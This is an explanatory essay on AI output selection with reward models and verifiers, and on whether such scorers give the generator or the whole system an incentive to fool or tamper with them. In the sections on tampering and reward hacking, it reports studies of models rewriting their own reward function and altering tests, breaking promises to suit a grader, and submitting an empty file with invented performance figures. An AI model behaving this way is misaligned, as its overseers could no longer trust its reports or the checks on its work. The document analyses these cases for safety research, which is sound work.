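# Selecting AI outputs with reward models and verifiers after training: does it create an incentive to influence the scorer?

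## How a scorer can keep choosing outputs after training ends

In output selection, an AI system produces several candidate answers to one request, a scoring program rates them, and the user receives only the highest-rated one. Developers use it mostly where attempts are easy to generate but correct answers are rare, as in hard mathematics and programming. The scoring program is often the same one, or the same kind, that supplied reward during training. This overlap interests AI safety researchers, who have long worried about systems that pursue reward by taking control of its source. It is much less clear how that worry applies after training, when the scores only determine which answer the user receives.

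### Generators and scorers

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Ordinary software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different answers. A model used to propose candidate answers in this way is called a *generator*.

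A model's answers to the same question can differ a great deal. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro one problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition 200 times. The model gave the wrong answer "1" in 124 attempts and the correct answer, 601, in only one. The model could in a sense solve the problem, but a user who asked once would have been very unlikely to see the correct answer.

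Picking the one good output from a set of candidates requires a *scorer*, which is anything that reads or runs a candidate and returns a number or a pass/fail mark. Scorers vary a lot in how they work and how they fail.

| Scorer | What it does | How a bad candidate can get a good mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A neural network predicts how good people would judge the output to be, having learned from earlier human judgements | The output resembles things people liked, without being good |
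| Outcome verifier | A neural network reads the finished answer and estimates whether it is correct | A fluent argument hides an error |
| Step-by-step verifier | A neural network marks each step while the solution is still growing | Every step looks fine and the plan leads nowhere |
| Test suite | Software runs a candidate program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones | The program fails only on inputs that nobody chose |
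| Proof checker | Software accepts a proof in a formal language only if every step obeys the rules of logic | The formal statement differs from the theorem someone meant to prove |

The last piece is the *selector*, the rule that turns scores into a choice. "Return the highest-scoring candidate" is the usual one.

We can only select outputs by a score that stands in for quality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) base their analysis in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* on the gap between the two. They assume that the designer has only an imperfect estimate of the true reward, which might be human approval, acceptance by a proof checker or a pass from a set of software tests. If selection optimises that estimate too strongly, true quality can fall while the score still rises, which researchers call over-optimisation.

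### Reward in training, scores in deployment

Strictly speaking, reward is part of a training method called reinforcement learning. The generator produces an answer, a scorer assigns it a reward, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the generator's weights to make similar answers more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was low. After many thousands of repetitions, the generator responds differently to the same prompts.

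In deployment, a selector uses the scores only to decide which finished text to deliver. The scorer may be the same network used in training, and its scores may be on the same scale, but no algorithm uses them to update the generator's weights. The next person to ask the same question therefore gets the same generator with the same output probabilities.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses scores both during and after training. The team trained a verifier to read proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose and give each one 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from small errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. They then used the verifier as the source of reward for training a proof generator. The generator also had to append a review of its own proof, and about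 a quarter of its reward depended on whether the review was accurate. The team's stated aim was to make the model "explicitly aware of its reward function". After training, they used scores of the same type to sort the generator's proofs in a large search, without changing its weights any further.

In practice, selection can easily become part of training. A developer can collect the winners of a selection round and train on them, so that the scores indirectly affect the weights. Huang and colleagues observe that laboratories use best-of-N and similar methods throughout the later stages of training as well as after it. Shao and colleagues used a similar method between their training rounds, called rejection fine-tuning, in which developers filter a model's outputs and train it further on those that pass. Below, "deployment" means the case where the weights stay fixed.

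### Best-of-N sampling, with an example

The simplest selection method is best-of-N sampling, and it has three steps:

1. Draw N complete answers from the generator, each independently of the others.
2. Get a score for each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The competition problem above shows the procedure at work. It asks how many triples of nonnegative whole numbers add up to 300 and also satisfy a second, more complicated equation. Zhao and colleagues scored each solution by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro several times over whether it was correct and averaging the verdicts. Suppose that N had been four and that the draws had happened to include the lucky one. With the scores that the researchers report for these final answers, the round would have looked like this:

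| Candidate | Final answer | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.36 | discarded |
| B | 6 | 0.76 | discarded |
| C | 601 | 0.98 | delivered |
| D | 0 | 0.52 | discarded |

Now take stock of what the round did to the generator.

- Information about the scores that reached it: none.
- Information about the rival candidates that reached it: none.
- Weights that changed: none.

The scores changed only the text on the user's screen. If the user asked again, the generator would be just as likely to answer "1" as before.

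Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote and scored the solutions here. The example still holds because the run that wrote candidate C had ended before any run began to score it, and nothing passed from the scoring runs back to the writing run. "Generator" and "scorer" are names for roles, and one network can fill both.

Selecting outputs this way can produce large gains. On 15 problems from the competition, Zhao and colleagues report 1 correct answer when the model tried each problem once, 4 when they drew 200 solutions per problem and took the most common answer, and 8 when they took the highest-scoring of 200. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from single runs on a small exam, but the reason for the pattern is clear. A majority vote also selects an answer, without a scorer, but on the problem above it returns "1" however many samples are drawn. A scorer can select a correct answer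 even if it appears only once in 200 samples.

### Three methods that select along the way

Verifier-guided search selects among partial solutions instead of waiting for complete answers, as best-of-N does. The generator writes the opening step of several solutions, a step-by-step verifier scores each one, and the selector keeps the few most promising and drops the rest. The generator then continues from those it kept, and the cycle repeats until a solution is finished. The generator still receives no score, but the scores shape its input by determining which partial solutions are removed.

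Reward-guided decoding applies a scorer at every token. The generator computes its usual probabilities for the next token, the scorer estimates how well the answer would turn out with each candidate, and the software shifts probability towards the better-rated candidates before sampling one. For example, if the generator gives one word a 60 per cent chance and another 30 per cent, but the scorer rates continuations from the second word much higher, the second word can become the more likely choice. The combined system then writes with probabilities that differ from the generator's own, even though the generator's weights haven't changed.

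In evolutionary program search the candidates are computer programs and the selection runs over many generations. The best-known system of this type is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and its cycle goes roughly as follows:

1. A component called the prompt sampler assembles a prompt for the language models, drawing on programs from earlier rounds.
2. Two Gemini models, a fast one for breadth and a stronger one for depth, propose new programs.
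3. Automated evaluators run each program and score it.
4. A database stores the programs, and an evolutionary algorithm decides which of them will go into later prompts.

According to Google DeepMind, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found had been in use for over a year by May 2025 and recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Another discovery sped up a core calculation in Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on, by 23 per cent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

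Some systems mix these methods and can give the generator much more of the scorer's feedback. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs of a statement and had the model write 64 reviews of each. They kept the 64 proofs with the best average scores, paired each with eight of its reviews (favouring reviews that found faults), and gave every pair back to the generator with a request for a better proof. The generator's weights did not change, but unlike in best-of-N, it received feedback on its outputs. The search ran for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 reviews. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

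### Where selection is in use

*Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (2025) distinguishes two ways to use extra computation. A model can produce a single longer chain of reasoning, as it learned to do in training, or it can produce several outputs in parallel, from which a search procedure picks. A scorer, in the sense meant here, is used in the second method. Companies sell both under similar names, so a product that offers to "think longer" does not necessarily select among outputs.

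The clearest descriptions of the method come from benchmark results. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025) described sampling many independent lines of thought from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and choosing among them by vote, by asking a second copy of the model to check the work, or with a learned scoring model. With the equivalent of 256 samples and the learned scorer, the model reached 84.8 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and accuracy kept rising past the point where voting stopped helping. Anthropic said the newly released model did not include this feature.

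Anthropic described a two-stage method for selecting Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4's outputs on a benchmark of real software repairs. Its researchers sampled several attempts at each repair, discarded any that broke the tests visible in the code, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Opus 4's score rose from 72.5 to 79.4 per cent and Sonnet 4's from 72.7 to 80.2. The announcement does not describe the scoring model or give the number of attempts. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* points out that users had no access to the version behind the higher scores.

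OpenHands, which develops a coding agent, was more open about its scorer. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* explains that the developers trained a dedicated critic on records of earlier attempts, using software test results as the signal of success. Letting the critic choose among five attempts raised the score from 60.6 to 66.4 per cent.

It is harder to tell what paying customers get. OpenAI has sold a "Pro" setting across several generations of models. The GPT-5 system card describes the Pro version as the ordinary reasoning model with "parallel test time compute", meaning that it does several pieces of work at once while answering. OpenAI used nearly the same words for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Its developer documentation for GPT-5.6 describes "more model work" that ends in a single final answer. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*,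 and its help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, list the subscriptions that include the Pro version. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, describes GPT-6 Astra Pro as the same underlying model in a different mode.

None of these descriptions explains how the system turns many pieces of work into one answer. A reward model might pick a winner, the system might take a vote, or a further run of the model might read all the drafts and write a new one. Only the first clearly involves a scorer choosing among outputs, and outsiders have little evidence about which method is used. When OpenAI published results for the Pro versions of GPT-5.6, The Decoder noticed that the paper left out how many tokens those runs had used, though it gave that figure for the standard models. In the discussion around *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong,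 one suggestion for roughly imitating the Pro versions is to query the ordinary model many times and have a model choose the best response. This is best-of-N with a language model as the scorer, but it is only a guess at what OpenAI does.

Google and xAI also leave parts of their products' selection methods unexplained. Google states that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for its top-tier subscribers, explores several hypotheses in parallel, but does not say in that description how it chooses one. Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents side by side. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, Elon Musk said that they reach a decision by "comparing notes" and not by majority vote, which may involve no separate scorer. The research agent Aletheia has a more explicit design, in which a verifier can pass a candidate solution, send it to a reviser for small repairs, or send the generator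 back to the start (Google DeepMind, 2026).

Scorer-based selection is well documented in published benchmark results, in research agents and in AlphaEvolve, whose discoveries run in Google's data centres. For the premium chat products, the companies document only parallel computation, which doesn't show that a reward model picks the final output.

### What might have the incentive

A long-standing worry is that an agent that receives reward while it acts would gain by taking control of the reward's source. A deployed scorer looks like a source of reward because it scores outputs and those with high scores are chosen. Would anything in this setup gain by controlling the scorer, as that agent would?

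Here, a decision-maker has an "incentive" to influence something if doing so is a means to a higher value of whatever its choices maximise. This meaning is causal and implies nothing about feelings or wishes. A bad output can get a high score in two ways. Fooling the scorer means producing an output that an unaltered scorer rates too highly, such as a slick derivation of the answer "1" that gets 0.99 from the checker. Tampering with the scorer means changing the scorer, its inputs or its records so that it reports a higher score, for example by overwriting the stored 0.36. A program that runs on the same machine as its evaluator might be able to tamper with it, but a page of mathematics that another model only reads has no obvious way to do so.

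Whether the AI has an incentive to influence its scorer also depends on what "the AI" refers to. The narrowest reading is the generator alone. In best-of-N, the generator is a fixed function that finishes its work before scoring starts and stays the same whether its candidate wins or loses, so a high score appears to do nothing for it. But a generator that was previously trained against a similar scorer may have learned to write in ways that suit that scorer.

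The generator and selector can also be viewed as one system. That system returns the highest-scoring option it has found, and a larger N gives it higher-scoring options to return. From the outside, it behaves like a score maximiser, although neither part is one alone, because the generator doesn't use the score and the selector can only choose from what the generator proposes. This distinction already affects how OpenAI tests for safety. OpenAI generally treats safety tests of GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro because the underlying model is the same, but it tests the Pro setting separately where it judges that the parallel work could change the risks. In effect, it treats the whole system as a possible source of risk beyond the generator.

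The third possibility is a loop that runs for many rounds, as in AlphaEvolve or the DeepSeek proof search. High-scoring outputs go into later prompts and influence what the generator proposes next, so traits that score well can accumulate over the rounds even though the model's weights don't change. Unlike best-of-N, a loop also has later rounds that an output can affect. An early program that changed how the evaluator treats later ones would keep benefiting its descendants, but only if it had some way to reach the evaluator.

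## The view that selection gives the model no incentive

If "the AI" means only the generator, there is a good case that best-of-N sampling gives it no incentive to influence its scorer. The case builds on a 2022 argument by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner that a model need not come to want reward, even while reward is changing its weights during training. A deployed scorer doesn't change the weights, so it should have even less influence on what the model pursues.

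### What reward does to a model in training

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to run again in similar situations, and that those computations may have nothing to do with reward. Textbooks often define reinforcement learning as learning to act in ways that maximise a numerical reward, and many people concluded that a clever enough trained system would want reward and take control of whatever supplies it. The paper argues that this conclusion misunderstands what reward does in training.

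Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing behind what the robot just did, perhaps something like "if there is trash ahead, pick it up". Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes it. Pressing the button would make it more likely to press the button again, but its training has given it no reason to want that. It even has a reason not to press it, because a robot that trained itself to press buttons would stop putting trash away.

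Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce systems that want reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people who mainly want to pass on their genes. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours a robot that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward.

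Mathematical proofs also show that some learning algorithms end up with whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Turner thinks these proofs are irrelevant in practice because they assume a learner that tries everything, and a real system that did so would soon destroy itself. His replies show that training isn't guaranteed to produce a "reward optimiser", by which he means a system that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. They don't show how often training might produce one anyway.

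Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) makes the same point by comparing reinforcement learning to dog breeding. If you ask 100 dogs to sit, breed from those that do, kill the rest and keep repeating this, you eventually have dogs that sit on command, although none ever got a biscuit. Ringer thinks this is closer to how training works than the common comparison to giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. A model in training likewise never receives its score, which the software uses only to alter the weights. Ringer therefore recommends thinking of training as selection and dropping the language of incentives.

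Ringer describes two ways that training could still produce deception. People may approve of bad behaviour because they misjudge it, and training then reinforces that behaviour. Training may also happen to favour a model with an internal goal closely tied to human approval, and such a model would have a reason to deceive. Ringer objects to treating the second outcome as automatic.

### A thousand identical samples

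Both essays are about training, but the argument carries over easily to a deployed generator with fixed weights. In Ringer's analogy, the selected dogs have descendants, so selection affects later generations. Best-of-N sampling only picks the best of many outputs and leaves the generator unchanged.

Suppose a system draws 1,000 answers to a question. As in the competition example, no run receives the scores or the result of the selection, and no training reinforces the winning answer afterwards. The runs also get no information about how many answers are drawn, so the software computes each answer exactly as it would have computed a single one. Raising N from 1 to 1,000 therefore can't make the generator try harder to score well.

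Selection can still greatly change what the user sees. If one answer in 1,000 contains an error that causes the scorer to wrongly give it the top mark, a user who receives a single sample has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting such an answer. With 1,000 samples, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and the selector will return it if nothing else scores as high. The generator still produces these answers at a rate of one in 1,000.

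*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, warns that behaviour that looks designed to reach an outcome may come from something that predicts and plans, or may just be what survived a selection process. The essay gives Turner's argument as one example. Someone who read only the winning answers could therefore suspect the generator of trying to deceive when selection had produced that appearance. A commenter objected that the usual training procedure isn't obviously selection, since it keeps no pool of candidates and rejects none. Best-of-N keeps a pool and rejects all but one candidate, so "selection" arguably describes deployment better than training.

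The premise that no sample learns whether it won supports the argument less than it seems to. People write wills with great care though they never learn how things turned out, and a generator that already planned around its scorer could do the same. The more important premises are that the computation is identical for every N and that nothing reinforces the winner. They show that selection can't create a motive to please the scorer, but they don't rule out that the generator already had one. If earlier training had taught it to write for graders, it would do so in every sample, whether it produced one or 1,000.

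A small training experiment gives some support to the idea that reinforcement is what matters. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition the model's grade was its reward, and in another the researchers ignored the grade and rewarded true accuracy. On summarising news articles, the average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 in the first condition and 0.55 in the second, with both measured from 0 to 1. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from using the grade to update the weights. However, the models still overrated their work when the grade didn't affect the reward, so inflated grades can persist without being rewarded.

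The argument fails if information about the selection reaches the generator. A prompt might mention that 1,000 answers are competing or include earlier scores, and the generator can respond to this information even if its weights are frozen. The argument also depends on the weights staying fixed. If developers later train on answers from deployment, a generator that expected this could treat any answer as a possible training example.

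### Turner's 2025 restatement

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this "reward hacking" had refuted his view. He answered in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) that the term covers two different behaviours. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce highly rewarded output, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. In reward optimisation, a system tries to increase reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Turner thinks nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is specification gaming.

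Turner distinguishes specification gaming from reward optimisation by the system's reason for acting, so his distinction doesn't exactly match the one between fooling a scorer and tampering with it. A program with hard-coded test answers fools the scorer. Turner would call this specification gaming, unless the system wrote the program for the sake of a higher score, in which case he would call it reward optimisation. He accepts that nobody knows how to test reliably for the reason behind an action. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely, repeating what it has read about AIs, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

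Turner does say what would prove him wrong. He predicts that nobody will publish a reinforcement-trained system that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the finished task over the finished task without more reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and across varied tasks.
- The behaviour came from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that told it to maximise reward.
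- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

Turner's second prediction concerns whether the behaviour, if such a system does appear, comes from reinforcement learning itself or from stories about misbehaving AI in the model's training text. He would count the result against him if, for instance, the behaviour also appeared in a model that had never read about AI.

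He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Before reinforcement learning begins, models have now already been trained on a lot of text about reward, including the stereotype that smart AIs always seek it, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He has withdrawn his earlier argument that a system wouldn't know about reward early in training and so couldn't learn to seek it. He also now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

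A commenter on the 2025 essay agreed that current models aren't pure reward optimisers but thought they optimise reward "in some very weak sense". On this view, a model like OpenAI's o3 pursues "solving the task", but its idea of solving the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. The commenter expected that more training could produce at least partial "fitness-seekers", a category in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that includes reward-seekers and models that pursue closely related things.

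Another commenter doubted that the distinction matters unless an AI can overwrite the reward number in the computer's memory. The commenter added that a deployed system would presumably have no reward signal. Someone replied that it might have one if models keep learning while in use.

Participants also disagreed about an AI that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The dispute was over whether the timer is part of the reward function or just an input to it, like a camera. One participant thought it was an input but granted that there are edge cases. Overwriting the timer is tampering either way under the definition used here, which includes changing the scorer's inputs. Turner's category of specification gaming may therefore include some behaviour that would worry anyone running a scorer on the same machine as the generator.

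### How often models tamper

Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic. The researchers trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks it could game, beginning with flattery, and then tested whether it would rewrite its own reward function. Turner says it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The paper reports 45 of 32,768, and in seven of those the model also altered tests that could have exposed the change. Turner takes the low rate, far below 1 per cent by either count, as a sign that models don't care to tamper, but a 2024 model may also have rarely recognised the opportunity.

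More recent work makes it harder to believe that training leaves models indifferent to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied copies of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. Each copy then had to choose whether to break a promise to a supervisor to complete a task.

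| Point in training | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward completion | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed a grader would reward. This doesn't meet Turner's conditions, because the model earned its supposed reward by finishing the task, without tampering with the reward signal. Its motive is also unclear. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses the common reaction that o3 at this stage merely sought reward within each training episode, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is". For best-of-N, this means a generator could already be inclined, when it is deployed, to write for whatever scorer it believes is there. Drawing more samples wouldn't strengthen that inclination, but the argument from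 identical samples doesn't rule it out.

Cheating without tampering is more common, and it varies with training. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts and found that they used exploits in between 0 and 13.9 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model but trained mostly on examples, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. In one run, R1-Zero read the program that would check its work, inferred that the program never opened the submitted model file, and handed in an empty file with invented performance figures. This fooled the checker without altering it, much as one would expect from Turner's account of specification gaming.

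In a test of newer models, deliberate cheating seldom succeeded. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, checked 2,912 attempts at long engineering tasks for exploits and gave a zero to any attempt whose submitted work included deliberate cheating. This changed the scores of only eight attempts, because the other cheating attempts had already scored zero. However, the grader ran separately from the agent's workspace, so the small number may reflect the test's design as much as the models' motives.

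### Searching from outside the model

Turner doubts that the model itself will learn to optimise reward, but in best-of-N the software around the model does so. One of the examples of reward optimisation in Turner's 2025 essay is a system "searching at inference time for an input which maximally activates" its reward model. Best-of-N software runs such a search over whatever the generator proposes, and the search becomes more thorough as N grows.

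Turner can reply that his claim concerns the motives of the trained model. Developers wrote the search, and the generator would produce the same 1,000 answers if the selector picked one at random. He also limited his 2022 argument to methods that adjust a network directly from the rewards it earns, and accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would seize its reward. In a footnote, he suggests that the key factor may be how much of a system's computation comes from search while it runs. Other writers similarly distinguish direct optimisation, which searches for a good answer on the spot, from amortised optimisation, which relies on what the system learned in earlier training.

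This reply is sound as a claim about the generator's incentives, but it offers little reassurance about the answers users receive. In the example with 1,000 samples, the chance that at least one fools the scorer is 63 per cent whether or not the generator has any motive to fool it.

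## The view that the generator and selector together optimise the score

When someone uses a best-of-N product, the answer they see comes from the generator, scorer and selector running as one program. On the opposing view, "the AI" is that whole program.

The LessWrong discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* briefly states this view. Someone had asked which reinforcement learning systems do pursue reward, given Turner's argument that trained models mostly don't. One answer started from Wikipedia's definition of mathematical optimisation, the selection of a best element from a set of alternatives according to some criterion. Best-of-N fits this definition exactly, because the selector returns the best of N answers according to the reward model's score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* also calls best-of-N perhaps the simplest way to optimise a "proxy objective", meaning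 a measurable stand-in for what people want.

By this definition, a shopping site that sorts kettles by price is also an optimiser, so meeting the definition is weak evidence that a system has an incentive to influence its scorer. The stronger version of the view depends on how a system arrives at its answer.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), written at the AI company Conjecture, distinguishes two ways of optimising. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each case as it comes up. For example, a chess program given only the rules can search through possible moves and replies, then choose the move that leads to the best positions. An amortised optimiser does the heavy computation in advance, using many past cases to learn a mapping from problems to solutions. It then handles each new case with one pass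 through that mapping, which takes little computation. "Amortised" refers to spreading the computation used for learning over all the later uses.

One commenter found Millidge's equations confusing and proposed simpler ones. Slightly adapted, so that a high score is good, the direct version is:

g(x) = the answer y in A that has the highest score r(x, y)

Here x is the problem, A is the set of answers that the system considers, and g(x) is what it returns. The amortised version is:

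g(x) = f(x), where earlier training chose f to do well on average over a set of examples

In best-of-N, A is the set of N candidates, and the score r is used to calculate the answer. In the amortised version, the score can matter only while training is shaping f. Millidge can therefore accept Turner's account of most trained models and still write that for direct optimisers "reward is very much the optimization target".

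Millidge expects direct and amortised optimisers to differ in safety. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can find answers arbitrarily far from anything it did before, while an amortised one tends to stay close to the examples it learned from. Best-of-N falls somewhere between the two, because it searches only the answers the generator proposes.

### AlphaZero as a mixture of the two

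Many strong systems combine amortised and direct optimisation. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, the amortised part is a neural network that takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of how the game will end. The direct part is a tree search that simulates those moves, evaluates the resulting positions using the network's estimates, and concentrates on the lines that look good. Millidge describes the same division of labour in AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, where the network gives the search good starting moves and removes the need to follow every line to the end.

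The LessWrong answer that counted best-of-N as optimisation also counted AlphaGo and AlphaZero. At each simulated step, AlphaGo adds the average value of the positions found so far beyond each move to a bonus for less explored moves, then picks the move with the highest total. It based those values partly on the results of simulated games played to the end. AlphaZero dropped these play-outs and uses its network's estimate unless the search reaches the end of a game. Its search therefore relies mostly on a learned estimate, as best-of-N relies on a reward model.

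Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen have argued about whether such a system optimises reward. Turner says that searching against a learned estimate doesn't make the whole system pursue the reward signal. It might pursue something that correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces. He would agree that it optimises reward if most of the optimisation came from explicit search on the reward itself. Branwen replies that the network is only a cache for the search. As the search tree grows, he says, it reaches real ends of games, and the network's errors lose their effect. He points out that Go programs of this type gave up territory when ahead to make the win safer, because their search counted wins and ignored the margin.

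Branwen's reply doesn't apply to best-of-N with a reward model. In a game, the final result corrects a bad estimate, but nothing corrects a reward model that overrates an answer, and drawing more samples gives the selector more overrated answers to find. These errors count against the quality of the result, but the system can still be said to optimise the score, because the score is exactly what the selector maximises. Best-of-N therefore arguably fits Turner's exception better than AlphaZero does. Turner could still say that the generator does more than the selector to determine the answer. Picking one answer out of 1,000 takes about as much information as ten yes/no choices, while writing each answer took hundreds of choices between words.

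### The same answers from search and from training

Robert Kirk, then a doctoral student at University College London, pointed out in a comment on Millidge's essay that language models already come in both versions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model to train the generator, while rejection sampling, here another name for best-of-N, uses the same reward model to score the generator's outputs. Reinforcement learning does the optimisation during training, after which a single sample is enough. Rejection sampling needs no further training once the reward model exists, but it has to repeat the optimisation for every request.

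Kirk noted that the match isn't perfect, because Millidge's amortised systems learn from solved examples, whereas reinforcement learning uses rewards. He suggested that training a model to imitate the answers selected by rejection sampling would be a closer match. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* similarly fine-tunes a model so that one sample approximates the result of best-of-N sampling, which makes the system about N times as fast.

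*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that best-of-N produces essentially the same distribution of answers as reinforcement learning from human feedback, provided that the training uses a suitably rescaled reward that keeps the answers in the same order. Someone who saw only the outputs might therefore be unable to tell which system had written them.

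### Replacing the scorer overnight

In the LessWrong discussion, Branwen used an example to distinguish agents that plan using a model of their surroundings from agents that repeat what earned reward before. A person who is told that their cheese has been moved can go straight to the new place, but a mouse has to try the old place a few times first. The equivalent test for a deployed system is to replace the scorer overnight, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the outputs change in the morning.

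Suppose a generator writes a short answer 20 per cent of the time and a long one otherwise. A best-of-16 system uses a scorer that always prefers long answers, so users almost always get a long one. Developers train a second system, a single model, to imitate the first system's winners, and it also writes long answers. The developers then replace the scorer with one that always prefers short answers.

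| System | Short answers before | Short answers the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 with the untrained generator | almost none | about 97% |
| Single model trained on the old winners | almost none | almost none |

The 97 per cent is the chance that at least one of 16 draws is short, or 1 − 0.8¹⁶. The first system responds at once because it uses the new score in computing every answer. The second keeps writing the kind of answer the old scorer scored highly until someone retrains it.

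Mixed systems would change only partly if their scorer were replaced. If DeepSeek replaced the verifier in its proof search, the selector would apply the new standard immediately, but the proofs would still come from a generator trained under the old one. The test can also miss a direct optimiser. For example, a new scorer that prefers answers in Welsh will change very little if the generator never writes Welsh.

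A trained generator may also change its behaviour suddenly if it receives information about the new scorer. In their blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example from a model late in training. A user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. For a clean result, the generator must therefore receive no information about the replacement.

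### Objections to the distinction

That example fits a wider objection to Millidge's essay, that amortised systems may differ less from direct ones than it suggests. Branwen sees no sharp line between the two, because training that merely reinforces past successes can produce a model that plans for reward. His example is a small network with memory that learns to follow a reward when the reward moves, even after the network's weights have stopped changing.

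Millidge accepts that an amortised system might contain a direct optimiser, but thinks current networks make this difficult because a single pass through them has a fixed length and no loops. One commenter replied that nobody knows what structure a direct optimiser needs. The commenter added that language models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest something close to search happens inside them. Another answered that a model could behave this way using learned rules of thumb, without searching.

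Commenters also questioned whether amortised systems are safer. One said that anything can be described as modelling a distribution of examples, so the description doesn't make a system harmless. Another pointed out that extra computing power can go into producing the training examples. If a search finds unwanted solutions and developers train on them, the amortised system will learn to produce them. Similarly, if a model is trained to imitate best-of-N and the winners include answers that fooled the scorer, a good imitator will learn to write such answers in a single draw.

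These objections weaken the case for treating the generator as a harmless collection of habits. They do much less to weaken the claim that best-of-N is a direct optimiser, because its search is a few lines of ordinary code that anyone with access can read. One commenter had expected the danger to take this form, writing that people can build direct optimisers "on top of amortized ones". Another noted that a system that writes a program to solve a problem is harder to classify, since the writing may be amortised while the program itself searches.

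### From optimising the score to influencing the scorer

The scorer-replacement test shows that the score controls what the system returns. For the system to have an incentive in the causal sense, it must also be able to raise the score by influencing the scorer.

A sieve passes the replacement test because changing its mesh immediately changes which stones come through. But it selects by size without having any aim that widening its own holes would serve. Best-of-N is more elaborate because it compares candidates with one another, but its choices are nearly as limited. In the round from the mathematics competition, the selector could only return A, B, C or D. Overwriting B's score with 1.00 would have raised the maximum, but the selector couldn't do that. The scores were also already final when the selector compared them, so its choice couldn't change them.

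The old argument about seizing reward concerns a different kind of direct optimiser from best-of-N. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Turner exempted from his claim, rates each possible action by the total reward it expects to follow. If taking over the source of reward would bring more reward later, that action gets a higher rating. An ordinary scorer evaluates only the text it is given, for example by estimating whether a proof is correct. The high scores that might follow from corrupting the scorer wouldn't raise the score of a candidate that described how to do it. Millidge puts AIXI and tree search in one category because both compute their answers on the spot. Best-of-N belongs there too, but it lacks the forecast of future reward that can raise AIXI's rating of tampering.

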